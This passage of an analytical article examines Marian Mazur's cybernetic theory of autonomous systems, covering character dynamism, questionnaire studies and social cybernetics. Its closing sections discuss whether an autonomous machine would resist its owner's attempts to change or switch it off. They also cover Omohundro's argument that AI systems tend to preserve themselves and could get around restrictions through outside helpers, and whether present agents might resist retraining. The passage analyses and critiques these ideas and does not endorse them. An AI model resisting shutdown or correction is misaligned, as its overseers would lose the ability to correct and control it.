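The rate is very high in infancy and falls towards zero, equalling $A$ at the age when total power peaks. A "current dynamism" that compared this rate with $A$ would therefore be positive in childhood, zero at the peak and negative afterwards, which is the life course Mazur described.

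The repair puts people in the wrong order. At age 20, the person in the table with $C = 0.2$ has nearly stopped growing, at about 0.4 per cent a year, and is ageing at 2 per cent, so their current dynamism is negative. The person with $C = 0.02$ is still growing at about 4 per cent a year, so theirs is positive, but Mazur's own formula ranks the person with $C = 0.2$ higher.

The constant version gives lasting differences between people but no decline, and the repaired version, which does give a decline, reverses those differences. A defender could instead let $C$ fall or $A$ rise over the years. That would work in principle, but it would need a law for how the coefficients change, and the curves for mass and quality would no longer be Mazur's.

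### A questionnaire for dynamism

Biernacka and colleagues used a three-part questionnaire to test the theory. In the first part, people read 35 sets of five sentences and choose the sentence in each set that fits them best. One set ranges from "Money slips through my fingers" to a wish to buy nothing. Each sentence in a set represents one of the five classes, and a person's score for a class is the number of times they choose its sentence.

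The second part measures dynamism as a single quantity, from 0 to 90. Its ten questions are about frequency or duration, such as how often people create or design something, how often time drags for them, and how long they hold a grudge. In the third part, people rate their agreement with nine sentences such as "I am extravagant".

The article reports a pilot with 55 people, although the abstract and the group totals give 54. The participants' average age was about 30. If Mazur is right, the dynamism score should correlate positively with exodynamic answers and negatively with endodynamic ones.

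| Class score from the first part | Correlation with dynamism |
|---|---|
| Exodynamic | 0.611 |
| Exostatic | 0.405 |
| Static | Not significant |
| Endostatic | −0.628 |
| Endodynamic | Not significant |

A correlation of 1 means that two scores rise together perfectly, and −1 means that one falls exactly as the other rises. Most of the pattern fits, and Biernacka and colleagues conclude that the results agree with Mazur's assumptions. However, endodynamic answers, in the bottom row, should have the strongest negative correlation but have no significant one. The sample may partly explain this, because hardly anyone in it scored near either end of the dynamism scale and nobody scored above 63.

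The correlations are limited evidence in any case, because the items came from Mazur's own statements and the same people answered all three parts about themselves. Someone who says that money slips through their fingers will probably also agree that they are extravagant. The five class scores must also add up to 35, so anyone who chooses more exodynamic sentences has fewer choices left for the other classes, and some negative correlations would appear even among unrelated traits. The pilot still gives some evidence that traits Mazur grouped together go together in people's descriptions of themselves, since the results could have shown otherwise. But Biernacka and colleagues never measured $C$ or $A$, so the results would equally support any other theory that predicts the same five types.

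The evidence on ageing is weaker. Age correlated significantly only with the endodynamic score, at 0.294, which would account for about 9 per cent of the variation in that score. The dynamism score was the more direct test, and age did not correlate significantly with it. Since age was tested against seven scores, a single correlation of this size may well be chance.

Biernacka and colleagues also used a program to sort people into groups with similar answers. One of the four groups, with 14 members, had average dynamism but the highest scores of any group on both the exodynamic and the endodynamic scales. This is awkward for the theory, which places the classes on a single line from surplus to deficit, so nobody should lean towards both ends. Biernacka and colleagues suggest that these people balance exodynamic behaviour with endodynamic attitudes, and they call the finding new but consistent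 with Mazur. It is at least as natural to conclude that the classes do not lie on one line.

### The larger study

The follow-up, *Character Dynamism Questionnaire*, had 211 participants. Most scales were reliable, meaning that people answered the items within a scale consistently. Cronbach's alpha, the usual measure of this, was above 0.7 for those scales but only 0.561 for the endodynamic scale. An unreliable scale weakens its correlations with other measures, which may help explain the missing result in the pilot. The low reliability also casts doubt on the pilot's one finding about age, which used the same scale. The results for age were inconsistent in the larger sample, and the study recommends further work on them.

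The study also found that a person's profile across the five classes accurately predicts their level of dynamism. Both measures come from the same questionnaire, so this result again reflects how well its parts agree.

Mazur had written that psychology and physiology lacked even an approximate term for dynamism. To check this, 111 of the participants also took a temperament test based on the work of the Polish psychologist Jan Strelau, who described temperament through traits such as emotional reactivity, endurance and briskness. Biernacka and colleagues had said in advance that dynamism would be temperament under another name if it correlated with all of Strelau's traits, a part of temperament if it correlated with one or a few, and something quite different if it correlated with none.

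The correlations were partial and low to moderate. By the rule set in advance, this makes dynamism a part of temperament, but *Character Dynamism Questionnaire* presents the result as distinguishing the two. Low correlations leave room for something that Strelau's test misses, but Mazur's claim that psychologists had nothing even close to dynamism looks too strong.

To test the theory itself, including its formulas, researchers would need evidence other than people's descriptions of themselves in questionnaires. They could follow the same people for decades to see whether their dynamism falls, or measure energy use in the laboratory to see whether it predicts how people handle money.

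### Change the situation, not the character

Mazur concluded from the rigidity of character that it is better to change a person's situation than to try to alter their dynamism through persuasion or training. A father whose son spends his monthly allowance in three days, for example, could pay him weekly instead of lecturing him about thrift. This advice would be sensible even if the energy theory were false, because a payment date is usually easier to change than a habit. However, people may also apply it to traits that would have changed with some effort.

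The theory of character also bears on schools, where pupils of every kind follow the same timetable. Mazur's criticism of schools predates the theory and was based on information. Budajczak recounts that in articles of 1965–67 Mazur called the mass school a "fossilised creature" and divided what it transmits into useful information, repetition of useful information, and noise. Useful information is what pupils will need as adults to control their own lives. He estimated that it took up 5 per cent of lesson time and noise 80 per cent, which leaves 15 per cent for repetition.

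Budajczak says that large surveys by the sociologist Zbigniew Kwieciński later supported these figures. Surveys can measure how little pupils retain or use, but the percentages also depend on who decides what is useful. A lesson on Latin roots is useful to a future doctor but not to a future plumber, and nobody knows which a 12-year-old will become.

Mazur wanted schools to teach fewer facts. He thought pupils should memorise only what they would need often and immediately, and learn to look up the rest. Forming and discussing views mattered more to him. He objected to dividing schooling into lessons, classes and subjects. In literature, he wanted teachers to offer samples and let pupils exchange opinions, because compulsory reading could put them off books for life. He also complained that schools had almost none of the feedback that would let pupils steer their own learning.

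Mazur was inconsistent about uniformity, since he also held that every pupil should master four foreign languages. Even Budajczak, who admires him, doubts that this would be useful.

A teacher could object that upbringing has little point if character is fixed. In Mazur's theory, however, the surroundings can change what a person knows, though not their dynamism. Mazur allowed that the surroundings may also affect the breadth of a character, roughly how widely a person's behaviour ranges across the classes. An endodynamic boy could learn to share his toys and remain endodynamic. This is a fair reply, but if the behaviour teachers care about can change, it matters less whether something beneath it is fixed.

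Psychologists have mostly objected to the lack of evidence. Biernacka and colleagues accept this objection, and say that other scientists will not accept Mazur's ideas without data gathered by the ordinary standards of psychology. Wilsz, in contrast, holds that observation cannot reach the mechanism inside a person. Biernacka and colleagues also cite a study of anorexia by Starzomska, who used Mazur's model to reconstruct how the illness develops. She found that the model's conclusions fitted therapists' experience, but she described serious limits and difficulties in using the model and asked for more research before anyone relied on it in practice.

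*The Dynamism of Character as a Tool for Supporting Teachers* (Ziębacz, 2024) proposes using dynamism in inclusive education, where pupils with very different needs learn together. The published tests offer little support for this, since the youngest person in the pilot was 17. The scale would also be of little use to a teacher for telling pupils apart, because Mazur classed children as exodynamic, which would put nearly the whole class at one end.

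## Societies and machines as autonomous systems

In Mazur's theory, every pupil in a school class is an autonomous system. Wilsz (2016) adds in *Funkcjonowanie ucznia w procesie edukacyjnym ze względu na jego homeostatyczny mechanizm regulacji* that the class has a "social homeostasis", a function of the homeostases of its members. Mazur and his followers apply the idea to whole countries. If a society is an autonomous system, its own members can manage it, but outsiders cannot do so against its interests.

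Outsiders can still influence an autonomous state. The sociologist Wyleżałek, in *Procesy globalne* (2026), accepts that such a state takes in energy and information from its surroundings, and considers it autonomous if it can make decisions in its own interest. By this standard, a government that gives in to trade sanctions because holding out would do more harm is still autonomous. But almost any surrender could be described this way, so the claim needs an independent account of a society's interest.

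### Society, group and law

Mazur compared interests in a 1983 essay on social homeostasis. As Wyleżałek reports it, he distinguished the homeostasis of a society from that of a group within it, treated each as an interest, and asked whether they agreed with each other and with the law. For example, suppose that a village depends on a lake, the villagers need the fish to last, and a few families own most of the boats:

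| What agrees | Mazur's name for the case | At the lake |
|---|---|---|
| Society, group and law | Rule of law | The families also want the fish to last, and the law caps the catch |
| Society and group | Outdated law | Everyone wants limited fishing, but the law still bans it because of pollution that cleared years ago |
| Society and law | Criminal group | The law caps the catch, and the families poach |
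| Group and law | Ruling clique | The families get the cap lifted and legally empty the lake |
| Nothing | Anarchy | The villagers want limited fishing, the families want no limits, and the law bans all fishing |

These are the five ways to sort three things into sets whose members agree. Each of the three pairs either agrees or does not, which gives eight combinations. Only Mazur's five remain if two things that both agree with a third must also agree with each other.

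Interests and laws often don't fit that rule. Suppose the law caps the total catch but does not specify who may take it. The villagers want to share it among small boats, and the families want all of it. Both wishes are lawful, but they conflict. Much of ordinary politics involves lawful conflicts like this, which none of the five cases covers. In a passage quoted by Wyleżałek, Norbert Wiener described law as a way of adjusting people's behaviour to one another so that they can avoid or settle disputes. His description allows for lawful conflict, whereas Mazur's rule of law requires the interests to coincide.

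The cases are still useful for diagnosis, because they call for different remedies. An outdated law needs to be replaced, and Wyleżałek prefers a referendum for this, since rulers can limit a consultation to people who share their interests. A ruling clique may have to lose power. Górny's history of cybernetic views of law, *Cybernetyczne spojrzenie na prawo*, has as its motto Mazur's remark that understanding lets people replace irrational action or helplessness with rational action.

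Mazur also classified the ways in which rulers subjugate people. People take in and give out information and energy. Rulers can restrict each of these flows, which violates freedom, or force it, which violates dignity. Censorship restricts the information people take in, and compulsory political lectures force it on them. Rulers can also ban speech or extract confessions, and forbid associations or impose forced labour. Polish readers in 1983 would have recognised much of this, as martial law formally ended only that July.

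Wyleżałek adds an exception that weakens the scheme. She does not count a restriction as a violation of freedom if it stops "aberrant" behaviour from spreading, and she regards the opposite view as an attempt to destabilise society. But a ruling clique would also call its opponents aberrant, and the exception would then excuse the abuses that Mazur's classification helps to identify.

### Kossecki's social cybernetics

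Józef Kossecki, an engineer and political scientist who studied under Mazur, turned these ideas into a separate subject in *Cybernetyka społeczna* ("Social cybernetics", 1975). He added probability and statistics, because nobody can predict with certainty what each member of a large population will do. A traffic authority, for instance, cannot tell whether a particular driver will speed, but it can estimate how many drivers will and how much a higher fine would reduce that number.

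Kossecki held that rulers in developed societies control people mainly through information, by shaping the moral, legal and customary norms that guide decisions. He described any programme of control by what is controlled, the goal, the method and the controller, all of which can change over time. In a campaign against smoking, these might be smokers, a lower smoking rate, a tobacco tax and the health ministry. Formal cybernetics can leave out the controller, but Kossecki thought that social cybernetics could not, because the same tax might serve public health or the treasury, depending on who imposes it.

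He also ranked societies by how many of Mazur's organs they have. The "organiser" in his scheme is whoever controls the system for their own purposes:

| Type of system | What it has of its own | What the organiser does | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organised | Receptors and effectors | Supplies energy and information | Slavery |
| Controllable | Also an alimentator and accumulator | Sends instructions | A colony |
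| Self-controlling | Also a correlator | Shapes the structure to suit itself | A neocolonial state |
| Autonomous | Also a homeostat | No outside organiser | A sovereign democracy |

The last two types are hard to tell apart by observation, because neocolonial and sovereign states both have ministries, universities and an economy. An analyst has to know who can change the institutions and whose interest they serve. The scheme also does not explain why the autonomous state should be a democracy. A dictatorship can resist foreign control too, so Kossecki must also assume that a dictator does not act in society's interest.

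Universities taught social cybernetics until 1986. Wyleżałek suggests it was probably dropped because its practical uses threatened the communist system, and she does not rule out that it was used to steer the political changes that followed. She offers no documents for either suggestion. The state had shown an interest in the field by 1969, when the interior ministry published Mazur's book on cybernetics and management.

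Kossecki went on to found the informal National Information Academy, which deals with social control and information warfare and has had an online channel since 2014. His later work was more openly political. In a 2015 book, he argued that after the Second World War the meanings of words such as "patriotism" and "nationalism" had been manipulated to weaken national communities.

Wyleżałek continues this work at the Warsaw University of Life Sciences. *Procesy globalne* applies the model to globalisation. It treats media and intelligence services as receptors, research institutes and archives as parts of the correlator, farms and power producers as alimentators, and the army and police as among the effectors. *Cybernetyka a deformacja demokracji* also draws on Kossecki, as well as on political science and economics, and acknowledges that cybernetics is not a miracle tool.

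### Where is a society's homeostat?

The homeostat is much harder to locate. Wyleżałek's candidates are the state's leadership, social classes, voluntary organisations, and religious and secular institutions with moral authority. In Poland in 1981, the Communist Party, the Catholic Church and the trade union Solidarity could each have claimed the role, and they wanted different things. An analyst who chooses the homeostat by judging who served society's interest cannot then use the model to show who served it.

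A society may not have a single interest. Suppose three equal groups rank their priorities for public spending. The first prefers schools, then roads, then the army. The second prefers roads, then the army, then schools, and the third prefers the army, then schools, then roads. Majorities favour schools over roads, roads over the army, and the army over schools. The French mathematician Condorcet described this problem in the eighteenth century. Because of it, Wilsz's function from individual to social homeostasis cannot simply be majority rule.

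A defender could reply that a society's interest is whatever preserves its ability to govern itself, regardless of what voters prefer. This seems reasonable for invasion or famine, which threaten nearly everyone. It does not help with most government decisions, such as those about schools and roads.

The model also encourages people to look for an organiser where there may be none. Kossecki wrote that in cybernetics, goals, or chosen later states, cause earlier ones. Wyleżałek concludes that an analyst can work out an organiser's goal from events and their effects. Following the legal scholar Jacek Janowski, she argues that global changes are so fast and widespread that someone must be planning them from above. She allows that not every action is part of such control and that some actions have unforeseen results.

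The inference is weak, because the same effect can follow from many goals or from none. Mobile phones spread across the world within a few decades without a central planner, partly because each new owner made a phone more useful to everyone else. This is positive feedback, a basic idea in cybernetics. Wyleżałek describes her answers as hypotheses and leaves the calculations to later research, so the theory of central control has not yet been tested.

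### Do nations have characters?

Pawlak assigns characters to whole nations, but no measurement supports this. Nobody has shown that Mazur's five character classes form a single scale even for individuals, and the questionnaire studies did not compare nations.

It is not clear how a researcher would measure a nation's dynamism. They could average the dynamism of its inhabitants, but Mazur counted children as exodynamic and thought that dynamism falls with age. A country with many children would therefore score higher than one with many pensioners, even if people of the same age were identical in both. The researcher could instead treat the nation itself as the system, but its growth and ageing coefficients would then need new definitions. Growth could mean population growth or economic growth, and a country's population can shrink while its economy grows. It is hard to say what "ageing" would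 mean for a nation's material.

### Could a machine be an autonomous system?

Machines avoid one of these difficulties, because an engineer can usually say where a machine's parts are and what they do. Mazur defined his organs by function, so they can be made of anything. Wyleżałek quotes a passage from the 1966 book in which Mazur called the human organism the most complex and interesting of the autonomous systems, which makes people one kind among several. Bielecki held that autonomous robots have all six of Mazur's organs without being alive.

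Mazur had linked the concept to machines by 1968, as the title of his congress paper, *Concept of autonomous system and problem of equivalence of machine to man*, shows. The congress, in Vienna, drew more than 2,000 participants from over fifty countries, according to Kotarbiński (1969), in *XIV Międzynarodowy Kongres Filozoficzny*. In 1965, Mazur had tried to calm fears that cybernetics would degrade people. He wrote that an interpretation only explains reality and does not change it, and that sunrises did not disappear after Copernicus. He was defending human dignity, and his argument leaves open whether an autonomous machine would be safe.

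According to biographical accounts, Mazur advised on artificial intelligence at Rice University in Texas in 1977. The claim goes back to a 1987 biographical article in a Polish cybernetics journal. It is plausible, but without papers from the university it is unclear what he worked on or what he thought of the machines.

Święcicki, an engineer in Kraków, adapted the model to an artificial agent in *Inteligentny system w wybranej klasie dynamicznych środowisk decyzyjnych* (1999). The agent is a program that has its own list of goals, acts on its surroundings and adapts to changes in them. It has receptors and effectors, and between them are units that relate incoming stimuli to one another, store and modify goals, record which reactions brought rewards, and select the next reaction. It learns by reinforcement, so a rewarded reaction becomes more likely in the same situation. Święcicki implemented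 the system with artificial neural networks and genetic algorithms, which improve solutions by repeated variation and selection.

One of Święcicki's examples is a robot in charge of a nuclear power station. Instead of waiting for a fire and responding to it, as a conventional robot would, it would plan ahead for possible causes, such as an overheating core or a terrorist attack, which call for different responses. In another example, an agent is driving to a town as fast as it can and notices police patrols. Speeding might get it fined or cause a crash, so it looks for another plan, and if there is none, it gives up the goal and arrives late.

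Święcicki argues that the model is universal because it rests on processes found in every living organism, but this does not show that it applies to machines, which lack the history and chemistry that organisms share. The power-station robot foresees dangers and plans against them, but it does so to protect the power station on its operators' behalf. To be autonomous in Mazur's sense, it would also have to protect its own ability to control itself.

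### Would such a machine resist its owner?

Mazur's definition invites an argument that an autonomous machine would resist its owner. Its steps come from different people:

| Step | Origin |
|---|---|
| An autonomous system can control itself and counteracts the loss of that ability | Mazur |
| A machine could be such a system | Inference from Mazur's definition |
| An autonomous system can act in its own interest | Wilsz, following Mazur |
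| Its homeostat can block outside influence that conflicts with that interest | Wilsz |
| An autonomous machine would block its owner's attempts to change it or switch it off | Inference |

Wilsz, writing about pupils and teachers, holds that a controller and the system it controls are in conflict whenever their interests are contradictory, even if the conflict does not show. For a machine, this would mean that obedient behaviour does not prove agreement. It is not established that Mazur drew the conclusion in the last row or warned anyone against building such machines.

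One weakness of the argument is that Wilsz claims the system *can* block unwelcome influence, while the conclusion is that the machine *would*. A machine might be able to stop its owner from switching it off but have no reason to do so.

The step to "own interest" is also doubtful. A hospital's emergency generator may have sensors and a reserve fuel tank to guard against its own failure, but they are there for the patients' sake. A cleverer machine could protect its ability to control itself for a similar reason. In Kossecki's terms, it would be self-controlling but not autonomous, like the neocolonial state, and it would keep serving its owner as long as the owner could alter its correlator and its energy supply. In practice, then, the outcome depends on who can change the machine's structure. If the machine counteracts every loss of self-control, it will also counteract changes made by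 its owner, and the conclusion follows almost from the definition. If it makes an exception for its owner, it may be safe, but it is not fully autonomous.

### Wiener, Ashby and later writers on AI risk

Wiener's warnings about machines mainly concerned a different danger. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), he argued that if a machine acts too fast for people to intervene, they had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. He liked to illustrate this with W. W. Jacobs's story "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for £200 and receive it as compensation for their son's death. Wiener's machine does exactly what people told it to, whereas the machine in the argument from Mazur's definition has interests of its own. Better instructions would help with Wiener's machine but might make no difference to one with its own interests.

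W. Ross Ashby had already built a machine that resisted interference. His homeostat of 1948 consisted of four connected units, each with a needle that could swing to either side. If a disturbance pushed a needle too far, a stepping switch kept changing the unit's electrical settings until all the needles settled near the centre. If Ashby reversed one of the connections, the machine would change its settings until they worked with the new wiring.

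Mazur used "homeostat" for one organ of a system, whereas Ashby's homeostat was a whole machine. Ashby's device had no way to obtain its own energy and did nothing to stop anyone from unplugging it, so it was not autonomous in Mazur's sense. But it showed that a machine can undo what a person does to it without wanting anything. An autonomous machine could therefore block its owner's corrections without being conscious or hostile.

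Later writers on AI risk reached similar conclusions through different reasoning and do not appear to cite Mazur. The best-known early version is a 2008 essay on the "basic AI drives" by the American computer scientist Steve Omohundro, which is also available in Polish. Omohundro (2024) argues that an AI system could get around internal restrictions unless its designers worded them very carefully. For example, a system reluctant to alter its own machine code could put new algorithms into outside "assistants" or hire an agency to do the work.

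Omohundro argued from the economic theory of rational agents that a system with almost any goal has reason to preserve itself, because it cannot achieve the goal if someone switches it off. His argument is stronger than the one from Mazur's definition because it explains why machines built for other purposes might start to protect themselves. Mazur built self-protection into the definition, so the argument from it applies only to machines that already protect themselves.

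### Present AI agents

Present AI agents, which use a language model and software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, meet the first part of Mazur's definition to some extent, because they choose and correct their own actions. The second part, counteracting the loss of that ability, is harder to meet. An agent that saves notes so it can resume an interrupted task is protecting the task, and it may do nothing to keep its developers from retraining it. Resisting retraining would counteract a change to the agent's own controller, which is part of what the definition requires. But an agent that resisted only to protect what it took to be its developers' goals would still be closer to Kossecki's self-controlling system than to an autonomous one.

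Such agents have receptors in the channels that bring them text and images, a correlator in the trained network and its stored notes, and effectors in the tools they operate. They have no alimentator or accumulator of their own, so they stop when the company that buys their electricity stops paying. An agent that earned money and rented its own computers would have a crude alimentator, but it would still depend on people to maintain the hardware. Węgrzyn lists three basic ways in which organisms keep their material from degenerating, and technicians do all three in a data centre: they add material, restructure it and discard what has worn out.
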